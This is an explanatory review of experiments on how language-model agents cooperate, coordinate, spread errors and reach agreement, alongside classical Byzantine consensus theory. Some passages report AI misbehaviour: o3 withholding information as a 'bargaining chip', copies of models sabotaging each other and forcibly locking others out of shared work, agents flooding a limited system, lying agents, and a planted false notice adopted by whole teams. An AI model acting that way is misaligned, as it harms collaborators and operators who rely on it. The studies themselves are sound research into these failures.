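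Individual unreliability does more damage in the next stage, when agents choose whether to delegate. If a mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, and three agents each independently delegate 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Under mediation, it earned only 24% of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 76–87% for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the two versions of Gemini.

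Because the agents were told to maximise their own points, an agent that gives up points by refusing to delegate is acting against its only goal, so its refusal is a failure of ability. The results after selection also suggest that ability was the problem. Once the better-performing models had replaced the others, repetition, mediation and contracts all produced nearly full cooperation. If capable agents had profited from defecting under these mechanisms, selection would have reduced cooperation, as it did when there was no mechanism.

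However, the simulation could only change how common the six existing models were. It could not produce a model trained to exploit a mediator or a contract, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of such models to future work.

Contracts can also make results unequal, because they move payoffs between agents. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff under contracts, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

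In the stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better outcome, in which both players cooperate, and contracts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o or Qwen. Doubt about the partner can explain these failures, but selfishness cannot, because no agent gains by letting down a partner who cooperates.

### Contracts that agents negotiate in conversation

Agents in *CoopEval* could only choose among proposals, but in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents bargain over the terms of a contract. The agents cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with nearly all red chips and the other with nearly all blue, so they often need each other's help. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and an agent that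 doesn't gets nothing.

Help is hardest to arrange when only one player needs it. Suppose the stronger player can reach the goal alone and score 70, while the weaker player is stuck unless the stronger one gives up 5 points to help it make one move. With that help, the weaker player scores 75 and the stronger one 65, so a selfish stronger player would refuse. If the weaker player commits in advance to handing over 10 of its points, the stronger player ends up with 75 and the weaker one with 65, and both do better than they would without the deal.

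In one version without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's future moves, but nothing enforced the promises. Wyse and colleagues measured how often players broke them. This defection rate does not distinguish players who changed their minds from players who had run out of the right chips. A record of the chips each player held when the payment was due could show which had happened.

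They then added three kinds of contract. In the first, a language model acting as judge turned the negotiated terms into a structured list of payments, which took effect automatically after both players approved it. A player who lacked the chips for a promised payment immediately scored zero, whatever the reason. In the second, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move. The third transferred points at the end of the game, as in the example above.

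Wyse and colleagues tested six models from four developers and found that negotiated contracts could produce better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading. Agents did poorly on the unequal boards, where the contracts were meant to help most. Both players were always copies of the same model, so the results do not show how well different models would negotiate with each other.

The contracts also depend on the judge. Wyse and colleagues report that it was highly accurate, but a misreading would affect even two agents that intended to honour their agreement. As with the combining step in a vote, making the players more reliable cannot reduce the system's failure rate below the judge's.

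### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the incentive to defect. Ten copies of one model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing and the sender kept it, but sending did not increase the sender's own revenue. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

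A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. None of the eight models completed more than 79% as many. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With requests automated, the agents still decided what to send, while with replies automated, they still decided what to request and when to submit. The table shows output as a share of the program's.

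| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash evidently shared information when asked but was bad at requesting what it needed. The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini had the opposite problem. They did very well when replies were automatic but badly when they had to send the information themselves. Yadav and colleagues interpret this gap as unwillingness to cooperate.

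That interpretation fits o3 better than o3-mini. Automation shows which step fails, but not whether an agent overlooked a request or refused it. Yadav and colleagues also searched the private notes that agents wrote each round for language about withholding or bargaining. They found it in 39% of o3's notes but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. One of o3's notes described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". With nothing automated, o3-mini had also answered 95% of requests, so it may simply have had trouble handling the large number of automatic ones.

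Incentives should mainly help agents that are unwilling to cooperate, so they offer a further test. Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. In a separate condition, they told agents the best policy, which was to request everything, send whatever others asked for and submit at once. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while the explicit policy raised it only to 63. All the other models gained more from the policy than from the bonus. GPT-5-mini's output, for example, rose by 99% with the policy and 75% with the bonus. This suggests that o3 was the only model whose main problem was unwillingness, although a bonus may also remind an agent to do something it had overlooked.

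Explicit guidance also helped in earlier simulations by Piatti and colleagues (2024), which Yadav and colleagues cite. Models were better at preserving a shared resource when their prompts stated a moral principle.

Across the eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with output. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and all of them are now well behind the best models.

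### From ten agents to twenty

Yadav and colleagues repeated the experiment with twenty agents, who could complete a maximum of about 400 tasks. Most models completed more tasks in total but a smaller share of the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 20%, less than half its earlier share, though its results varied widely between runs. The shares of the two weakest models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, rose by about one percentage point.

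The paper reports a steeper fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency", the proportion of ready tasks that agents submitted, from 99.8% with ten agents to 73.2% with twenty. But for every model, the twenty-agent figure equals total output divided by 400. It therefore appears to measure something different from the ten-agent figure, and the comparison exaggerates the decline.

Doubling the number of agents reduced the better models' performance only modestly, partly because each task still needed only four pieces of information. If every agent had needed to agree, each task would have depended on twice as many agents. But the larger group did need more communication, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents sending 4.3 messages per completed task, up from 3.1.

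All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the experiment does not show how one unreliable agent would affect a group of reliable ones. The rules imply that it could do great harm. Suppose that the pieces are split evenly, one of ten agents never sends anything, and the others play perfectly. About 35% of the others' tasks would need a piece that only the silent agent holds. Agents cannot discard a task, so each of an agent's two task slots would stay blocked once it received such a task. Over 20 rounds, each of the nine would complete fewer than four tasks on average, instead of 20. In a group of twenty, the silent agent would hold half as many pieces, and each of the others would complete between seven and eight tasks. An agent that only occasionally overlooked a request would do much less damage, because the others could ask again.

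## Experiments with language-model agents sharing work

Most teams of AI agents share one job and have no separate payoffs, so no member gains by holding back. When such a team fails, the usual causes are mistakes, misunderstandings and the effort spent on coordinating. Researchers often measure these losses by comparing the team with a single agent that does the whole job.

### What two agents lose by splitting a task

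Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, made this comparison for pairs. They designed 32 types of puzzle, such as finding a route through a maze, that one agent could usually solve if it had all the information. They split this information in half between two copies of a model, so that neither had enough to solve the puzzle alone, and let them exchange up to 50 messages. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's. Each of 11 models attempted each type of puzzle 50 times.

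The weakest models scored about half as much in pairs as they did alone, and stronger models lost less. Every model's score dropped most on spatial puzzles, where one wrong step spoils the rest of the route, and least on constraint puzzles such as seating plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone.

Failed pairs tended to go wrong in one or more of four ways. An agent stated something that neither half of the information contained, failed to ask for facts that only its partner had, proposed an answer before combining the two halves, or accepted an answer without working through it again. Two thirds of failed runs had at least two of these faults. In one run, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed several walls on a street map with their row and column numbers swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the two agreed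 on a route based on the wrong wall positions.

Sun and colleagues then added one instruction to the prompt for each fault, which recovered about 38% of the loss. When they left out the instruction to rework the partner's answer, the other three recovered only about 10%. Both figures have a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The agents could evidently do some of the checking they had been skipping, but most of the loss remained even with all four instructions.

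Pairs of unequal strength did better than a weakest-link rule would predict. On the paper's baseline measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. Together they scored 0.73, whereas they would have scored about 0.35 if the weaker agent's mistakes had always decided the result. The stronger agent must have compensated for many of those mistakes, though the pair still scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without the weaker partner. Sun and colleagues tested only three such pairs, all with GPT-4.1 nano as the weaker agent.

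### How team structure affects errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with teams organised in four ways on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. They used nine models from three companies, which gave 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. All structures had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so team members had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

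| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with each other until they agree | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
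| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus some direct exchange between members | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, taken from records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for the others. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with their finding that independent teams had no coordination failures, since the members never communicate. Once they controlled for other features of coordination, such as efficiency and the number of extra turns, error amplification had no significant relationship with success.

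Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 23% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 5% more. With a lead agent, the rate at which agents overlooked something established earlier in the task fell from 16–25% to 8%. But communication also produced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated procedure. Checking also used part of the fixed budget, which helps explain why centralised teams made fewer factual errors than single agents but completed no more tasks.

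### Where extra agents stop helping

Across all the tasks and structures, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, but results varied greatly. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a centralised team 63%. The work divided naturally, because one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

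In the Minecraft tasks, success fell from 57% for a single agent to 35% for the best kind of team and 17% for independent teams. In one task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary.

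Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain while coordination takes as much work as before. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. Office work was one exception, with single agents succeeding 63% of the time and decentralised teams 66%. The statistical evidence for the interaction behind the rule also weakened when the analysis accounted for having only six sets of tasks, so 45% is a rule of thumb at best.

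The main comparison used teams of up to four agents. In a separate test with up to nine, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The total number of turns a team took grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. By that formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that takes one agent seven. On a fixed budget, each turn would have to be very short. A developer willing to pay for more computation could avoid part of this problem.

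More money doesn't help if time is the limit. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) had teams of three and six agents play a game in which they gathered resources and made tools before time ran out. Several properly equipped agents had to work together to collect the most valuable resources. The agents either sent no messages, followed a leader, or took turns speaking before anyone acted. The table shows average scores over five runs.

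| Model and communication | 3 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no messages | 809 | 691 |
| GPT-5.4, leader | 267 | 230 |
| GPT-5.4, speaking in turn | 182 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no messages | 147 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, leader | 39 | 142 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, speaking in turn | 29 | 27 |

Scores varied so much between runs that GPT-5.4's fall from 809 to 691 could easily be chance. Its fall from 182 to 35 when agents spoke in turn is much clearer. Six agents spent so long talking that they completed only 21 steps of the game, compared with 54 for three agents. The six agents' plans were sound, in that they never tried to collect anything without the right tools, but they had little time to carry them out. With a leader, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with the larger team, so a larger team can also gain from coordination.

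Large teams are less vulnerable to individual failures when the members don't need each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, that shared a forum while searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search, and within those parts both groups found a similar number per token. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil what the others had found, so the losses from individual failures added up but did not compound.

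### How one error spreads

When agents do build on each other's work, one agent's error can spread to all of them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process the way epidemiologists model an infection, following a single false claim through a team. Each agent has an *adoption probability*, the chance that it asserts or relies on the claim in a given round. *Coverage* is the average of these probabilities across the team. The team has reached a *false consensus* when coverage rises above a chosen level and stays there for a set number of rounds.

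Suppose that an agent reads messages from several others, and that each one who has adopted the claim passes it on with probability β. An agent that has already adopted it drops it with probability μ per round. If s_i(t) is agent *i*'s adoption probability in round *t*, then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − μ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on.

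For teams in which everyone reads everyone else's messages, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and μ at 0.025. An agent that hears the claim from one colleague therefore adopts it 37% of the time, and one that hears it from four adopts it 84% of the time. Once an agent has adopted the claim, it has only a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it.

While few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to spread if βk is greater than μ, where *k* is the number of colleagues each agent reads. (In an irregular network, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections replaces *k*.) With *k* at 4, βk is about 1.5. μ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the claim would tend to spread at first even if agents always dropped it after one round. To prevent this, agents would also have to be less ready to believe the claim. Reading more colleagues raises βk, so a fully connected team becomes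 more vulnerable as it grows.

The formula treats each message as a separate chance to persuade an agent. But copies of one language model may find the same claims convincing, so hearing a claim from four other agents would raise the chance of persuasion by less than the formula implies.

To test how far an error spreads, Xie and colleagues built teams of agents with six popular software frameworks and planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up adopting the notice, even in teams that included a reviewer or a quality tester. However, agents have good reason to trust their instructions, so a mistake that an agent makes during its work might not spread as easily.

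How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two teams organised around a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached every member. An error that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in one team and 16% in the other, so a central agent can limit the spread of workers' mistakes.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They counted 1.0 rounds of faulty work before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before a correction at step 6. More faulty work almost inevitably builds up before a later correction, so these figures don't show that agents resist correction.

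Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents and splits every message into separate claims. It checks each claim against a record of confirmed ones, sends back any that contradict the record and, depending on the setting, looks for evidence on uncertain ones. The program kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

Such a program always runs the check, whereas an agent may notice a problem and still leave it alone, as happened in 19 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated. People tend to act less when others could act instead, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in a team might do the same, but failure records alone can't show whether an agent left a problem to others or didn't realise it was important.

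### Lost and incomplete messages

Errors can also arise when a message between agents arrives late, incomplete or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, deliberately interfering with a message in most runs.

The study compared three kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor delegates the task to a worker and judges the evidence itself. The "flat" team is the same as the sequential team, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

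With faulty messages, the flat team succeeded 53.0% of the time, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The flat team did better because it had an extra copy of the evidence, not because it had no hierarchy. When the worker's message to the verifier was lost, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. When a message was lost earlier, before the two paths divided, the difference was less than one point.

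The overall averages overstate the flat team's performance, because five of the six types of fault in the main experiment affected the worker's final message and left the extra copy intact. In a follow-up test that exposed every path to the same fault, none of the 18 runs succeeded. The strict scoring also counted some runs with correct final answers as failures because the required evidence had not arrived.

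Agents could sometimes recover by obtaining the missing information again. In one set of website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a message containing the results of a step while the worker was still using the site. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which they received no other table failed.

Incomplete messages were harder to detect than missing ones. A missing message often leaves an agent waiting, which shows that something is wrong, whereas a message that lacks a few facts can look normal. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 21% of failures overall. The two problems also need different remedies. In a smaller experiment with 106 failures, resending messages and suppressing duplicates fixed 68%, and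 checking the evidence for gaps or inconsistencies fixed the other 32%, with no overlap between the two.

### When agents make the same choice

Agents can get in each other's way even if every message arrives and no agent makes a mistake. Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model on a software project at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". When another group had to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

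Each of these choices would be reasonable for an agent working alone. Unlike the shared faults described earlier, this kind of failure occurs only because many agents make the same choice.

The effect can be severe when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Repeating requests may help a single agent get its job accepted, but it blocks the system if all the agents do it.

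Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also settled on the same strategy, even though they could communicate. They all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards. Cooperation is particularly hard to restore after simultaneous defection with a strategy such as tit for tat, because no player is still cooperating for the others to copy.

Anthropic does not report how often such collisions occur. It expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. It also suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules. Simpler measures might also prevent some collisions, such as giving each agent its own name to use for branches or having it wait a random time before retrying a request.

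### Combining what each agent knows

Even identical agents may hold different information, which a team must then combine. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as investments. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

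A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. In groups running on Claude Mythos 5, a majority favoured the right option about 85% of the time, but in groups running on the other models this happened only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. For a group to succeed, an agent must recognise that its information matters and mention it, and the others must give it enough weight to change their minds. A failure at any of these steps can leave the group with its original, mistaken preference.

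In a second test, which had the opposite danger, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning of the lies, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed close to 85%.

Telling agents to be more sceptical could reduce the damage from a lying agent, but it could also lead them to dismiss one that is alone in knowing a decisive fact. Telling them to be more trusting would have the opposite effects. Agents need to judge each source by its past accuracy and by how well its reports fit with reports from other sources, which is harder than trusting every source more or less.

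### Whether better models remove the problem

The results for pairs and for combining information suggest that better models lose less by working together. The picture was more complicated in a longer project, in which Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed code changes, which took effect only after they were merged into the main version.

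With the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that agents merged fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but dealt with few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only agents using the newest model, Sonnet 5, merged most of their changes while also sharing files substantially. Assigning roles in advance, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

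Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts if a project divides cleanly, but it doesn't show that agents can handle work that depends on what other agents do. A high merge rate also didn't guarantee a good product, since all the games were poor, whichever model built them.

Newer models were also better at ending conflicts that began with a misunderstanding. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly locking the others out or never reached a settlement. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before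 making peace, so greater ability also let them do harm sooner.

As single agents improve, fewer tasks are worth giving to a team. In Yang and colleagues' game, three GPT-5.4 agents scored three times as much when they exchanged no messages as when they had a leader. Developers may respond by using one agent for jobs that used to need several. Teams would then mainly do jobs too large for one agent, and some of those will have many interdependent parts.

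Other failures have little to do with the model's ability. When a team had failed because of a faulty message, Zhou and colleagues recovered only 0.2–4.5% of failures by replacing the model, but 19–27% by switching to the flat team. Their three models did not include the strongest available. A stronger model might notice more often that something is missing, but it still could not use evidence that is no longer available to it.

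Making a model more capable may not make its copies behave less alike. Two equally capable agents with the same information and instructions have the same reasons to make the same choice. If both reliably find the best option, they will collide whenever only one of them can take it.

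## Agreement and voting protocols for faulty agents

Computer engineers have long built reliable systems out of parts that sometimes fail. They usually have several parts do the same job and combine the results by a protocol, a fixed set of rules that ordinary software can follow exactly. Some protocols get agents to agree on one value, such as which plan to follow, even if a few crash or lie. Others use voting to remove mistakes from an answer.

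### The Byzantine generals problem

The hardest failures to handle are *Byzantine faults*, in which an agent may behave in any way, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

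Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order to attack. Because both cases look the same to Lieutenant 1, he must attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor and did send different orders, Lieutenant 2 must retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

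A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, and then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

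In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors. If 3*f* members were enough, three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating *f* members, which is impossible. A group of 100 can therefore tolerate up to 33 traitors. Lamport and colleagues' protocol for larger groups adds a round of relayed messages for each extra traitor. One order takes 9 messages with four generals, 156 with seven and 3,609 with ten.

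Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, so loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order, because the order would lack the commander's signature. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants show them to each other and both fall back on the same default, such as retreat.

### Slow agents and dead agents

These solutions assume that a general can tell when a message is missing. Over a real network, a message that hasn't arrived may just be late. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one process may stop without warning. This holds even if no process sends false messages and every message eventually arrives.

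The proof considers processes that each start with a 0 or a 1. Suppose the starting values always settled the outcome. Changing them one process at a time would at some point change the outcome from 0 to 1, so two starting positions that differ in only one process would lead to different decisions. But if that process stops at once, the others cannot tell the two positions apart and must decide the same way in both. The outcome must therefore still be open in at least one of them. Fischer and colleagues then show that an unlucky order of messages can always lead from any open position to another, so the group may never decide.

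The theorem shows that a protocol can stall, not that it usually will. In practice, engineers keep the guarantee that processes will agree and give up the guarantee that they will always reach a decision. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes protocols in which correct processes never reach different decisions, however late messages are, and reach a decision once delays stay below some limit for long enough. The prize citation from the research conference DISC, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits the paper with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

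This approach needs 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* crashes and 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, and signatures no longer lower the Byzantine requirement. A group of *n* that may have lost *f* members can wait for at most *n* − *f* replies. Any two sets of that size must overlap, or they could decide differently, so *n* must be more than 2*f*. If *f* members may lie, the overlap must contain at least *f* + 1 members to guarantee that at least one is honest, so *n* must be more than 3*f*.

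The distinction between slow and dead agents matters with language models, because an agent that has been silent for ten minutes may have crashed or may still be reasoning. With a protocol of this kind, a badly chosen time limit delays the team but does not lead its agents to conflicting decisions.

### Agreement without correctness

An agreement protocol ensures that the agents who follow it end up with the same value, but that value can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty radar that sends meaningless readings to several processors. Their protocol makes every processor use the same reading, but only additional radars can show that the reading is meaningless. In the teams where Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice and every agent adopted it, the agents agreed completely on outdated information.

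The problem is worse for language models than for conventional computers. Wang and colleagues point out that an item stored by an agent can pass an ordinary integrity check and still be false, because the check confirms only that the item is intact. The protocols count an agent as honest if it follows the rules, even when it mistakenly reports something it made up as fact.

The protocols also give agents no reason to cooperate. An agent that breaks the rules for its own gain counts as faulty, and the guarantee no longer holds once a third of the group does so. The incentive to follow the rules has to come from elsewhere, such as fines backed by random audits. Agents that have agreed on a plan may still fail to carry it out.

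A protocol that tolerates a limited number of faulty agents gives little protection against faults the agents share. If each of ten agents independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, the group exceeds a limit of three only 0.1% of the time. If the agents share a model, and a flaw in it has a 5% chance of making them all faulty together, the group exceeds the limit 5% of the time.

### Language models trying to agree

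Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can reach agreement just by talking. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, which one of them had started with.

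Only 41.6% of 600 runs without any malicious agents succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none in either case.

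Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. Groups that failed usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad result. The stopping rule was meant to tolerate faults, but it made timeouts easy to cause. With four malicious agents, stopping required eight of twelve votes, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the malicious ones refused.

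The mathematical limits on agreement do not explain these failures, because every agent saw the same proposals and even the malicious agents had to send the same message to everyone. When all the agents were honest, a simple program that adopted the lowest number from the first round would have reached agreement immediately.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a classical protocol step in a similar game. The game had 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, plus malicious agents that pushed the numbers towards the two extremes. In one version, a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them, taking as many from each end as there were malicious agents. Any proposals left after this filter lie within the range of the honest agents' own numbers. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed, with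 ten runs for each figure.

| Temperature | No malicious agents | Two, no filter | Two, with filter | Four, no filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

By the 3*f* + 1 bound, 15 honest agents can in principle cope with seven malicious ones, so the unfiltered groups failed well below that limit. They still failed when allowed 30 rounds instead of 10. The filter also worked when nobody knew the exact number of malicious agents. When set to discard six numbers from each end, it produced agreement in every run with zero, two or four malicious agents. Without it, groups in the same test agreed only 60% of the time even when every agent was honest.

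The malicious agents had no information about the filter, and Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. Both experiments used small models, and stronger ones would probably do better at the game. Even without better models, a developer can have ordinary software collect the proposals, count the votes and apply the protocol, so that the language models supply only the content.

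### Voting on a million small steps

In those games any number would do, as long as everyone chose it. When a question has a right answer, voting can also correct mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues used this in MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in over a million steps without an error. Each voting agent sees only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and an answer wins once it leads every other by *k* votes.

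The formula given earlier for this rule, with an error rate of ε per vote and one plausible wrong answer, follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*. Swapping all the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The first sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − ε)/ε)^k times as likely as the second. The odds that the right answer wins the step are therefore ((1 − ε)/ε)^k to 1, and the chance of completing all *s* steps is

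P(success) = [1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k]^(−s)

When ε is 1%, raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 99. A task can then be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The next table gives the lead each step needs for a 90% chance of finishing the whole task without an error.

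| Error rate per vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 40% | 23 | 40 | 57 |

Building a lead of *k* votes takes about k/(1 − 2ε) votes on average, where ε is the agent's error rate. For a million steps, that is about four votes per step at an error rate of 1%, ten at 10% and 200 at 40%. Voting can make even a poor agent reliable if it is right more often than wrong, but the number of votes needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half.

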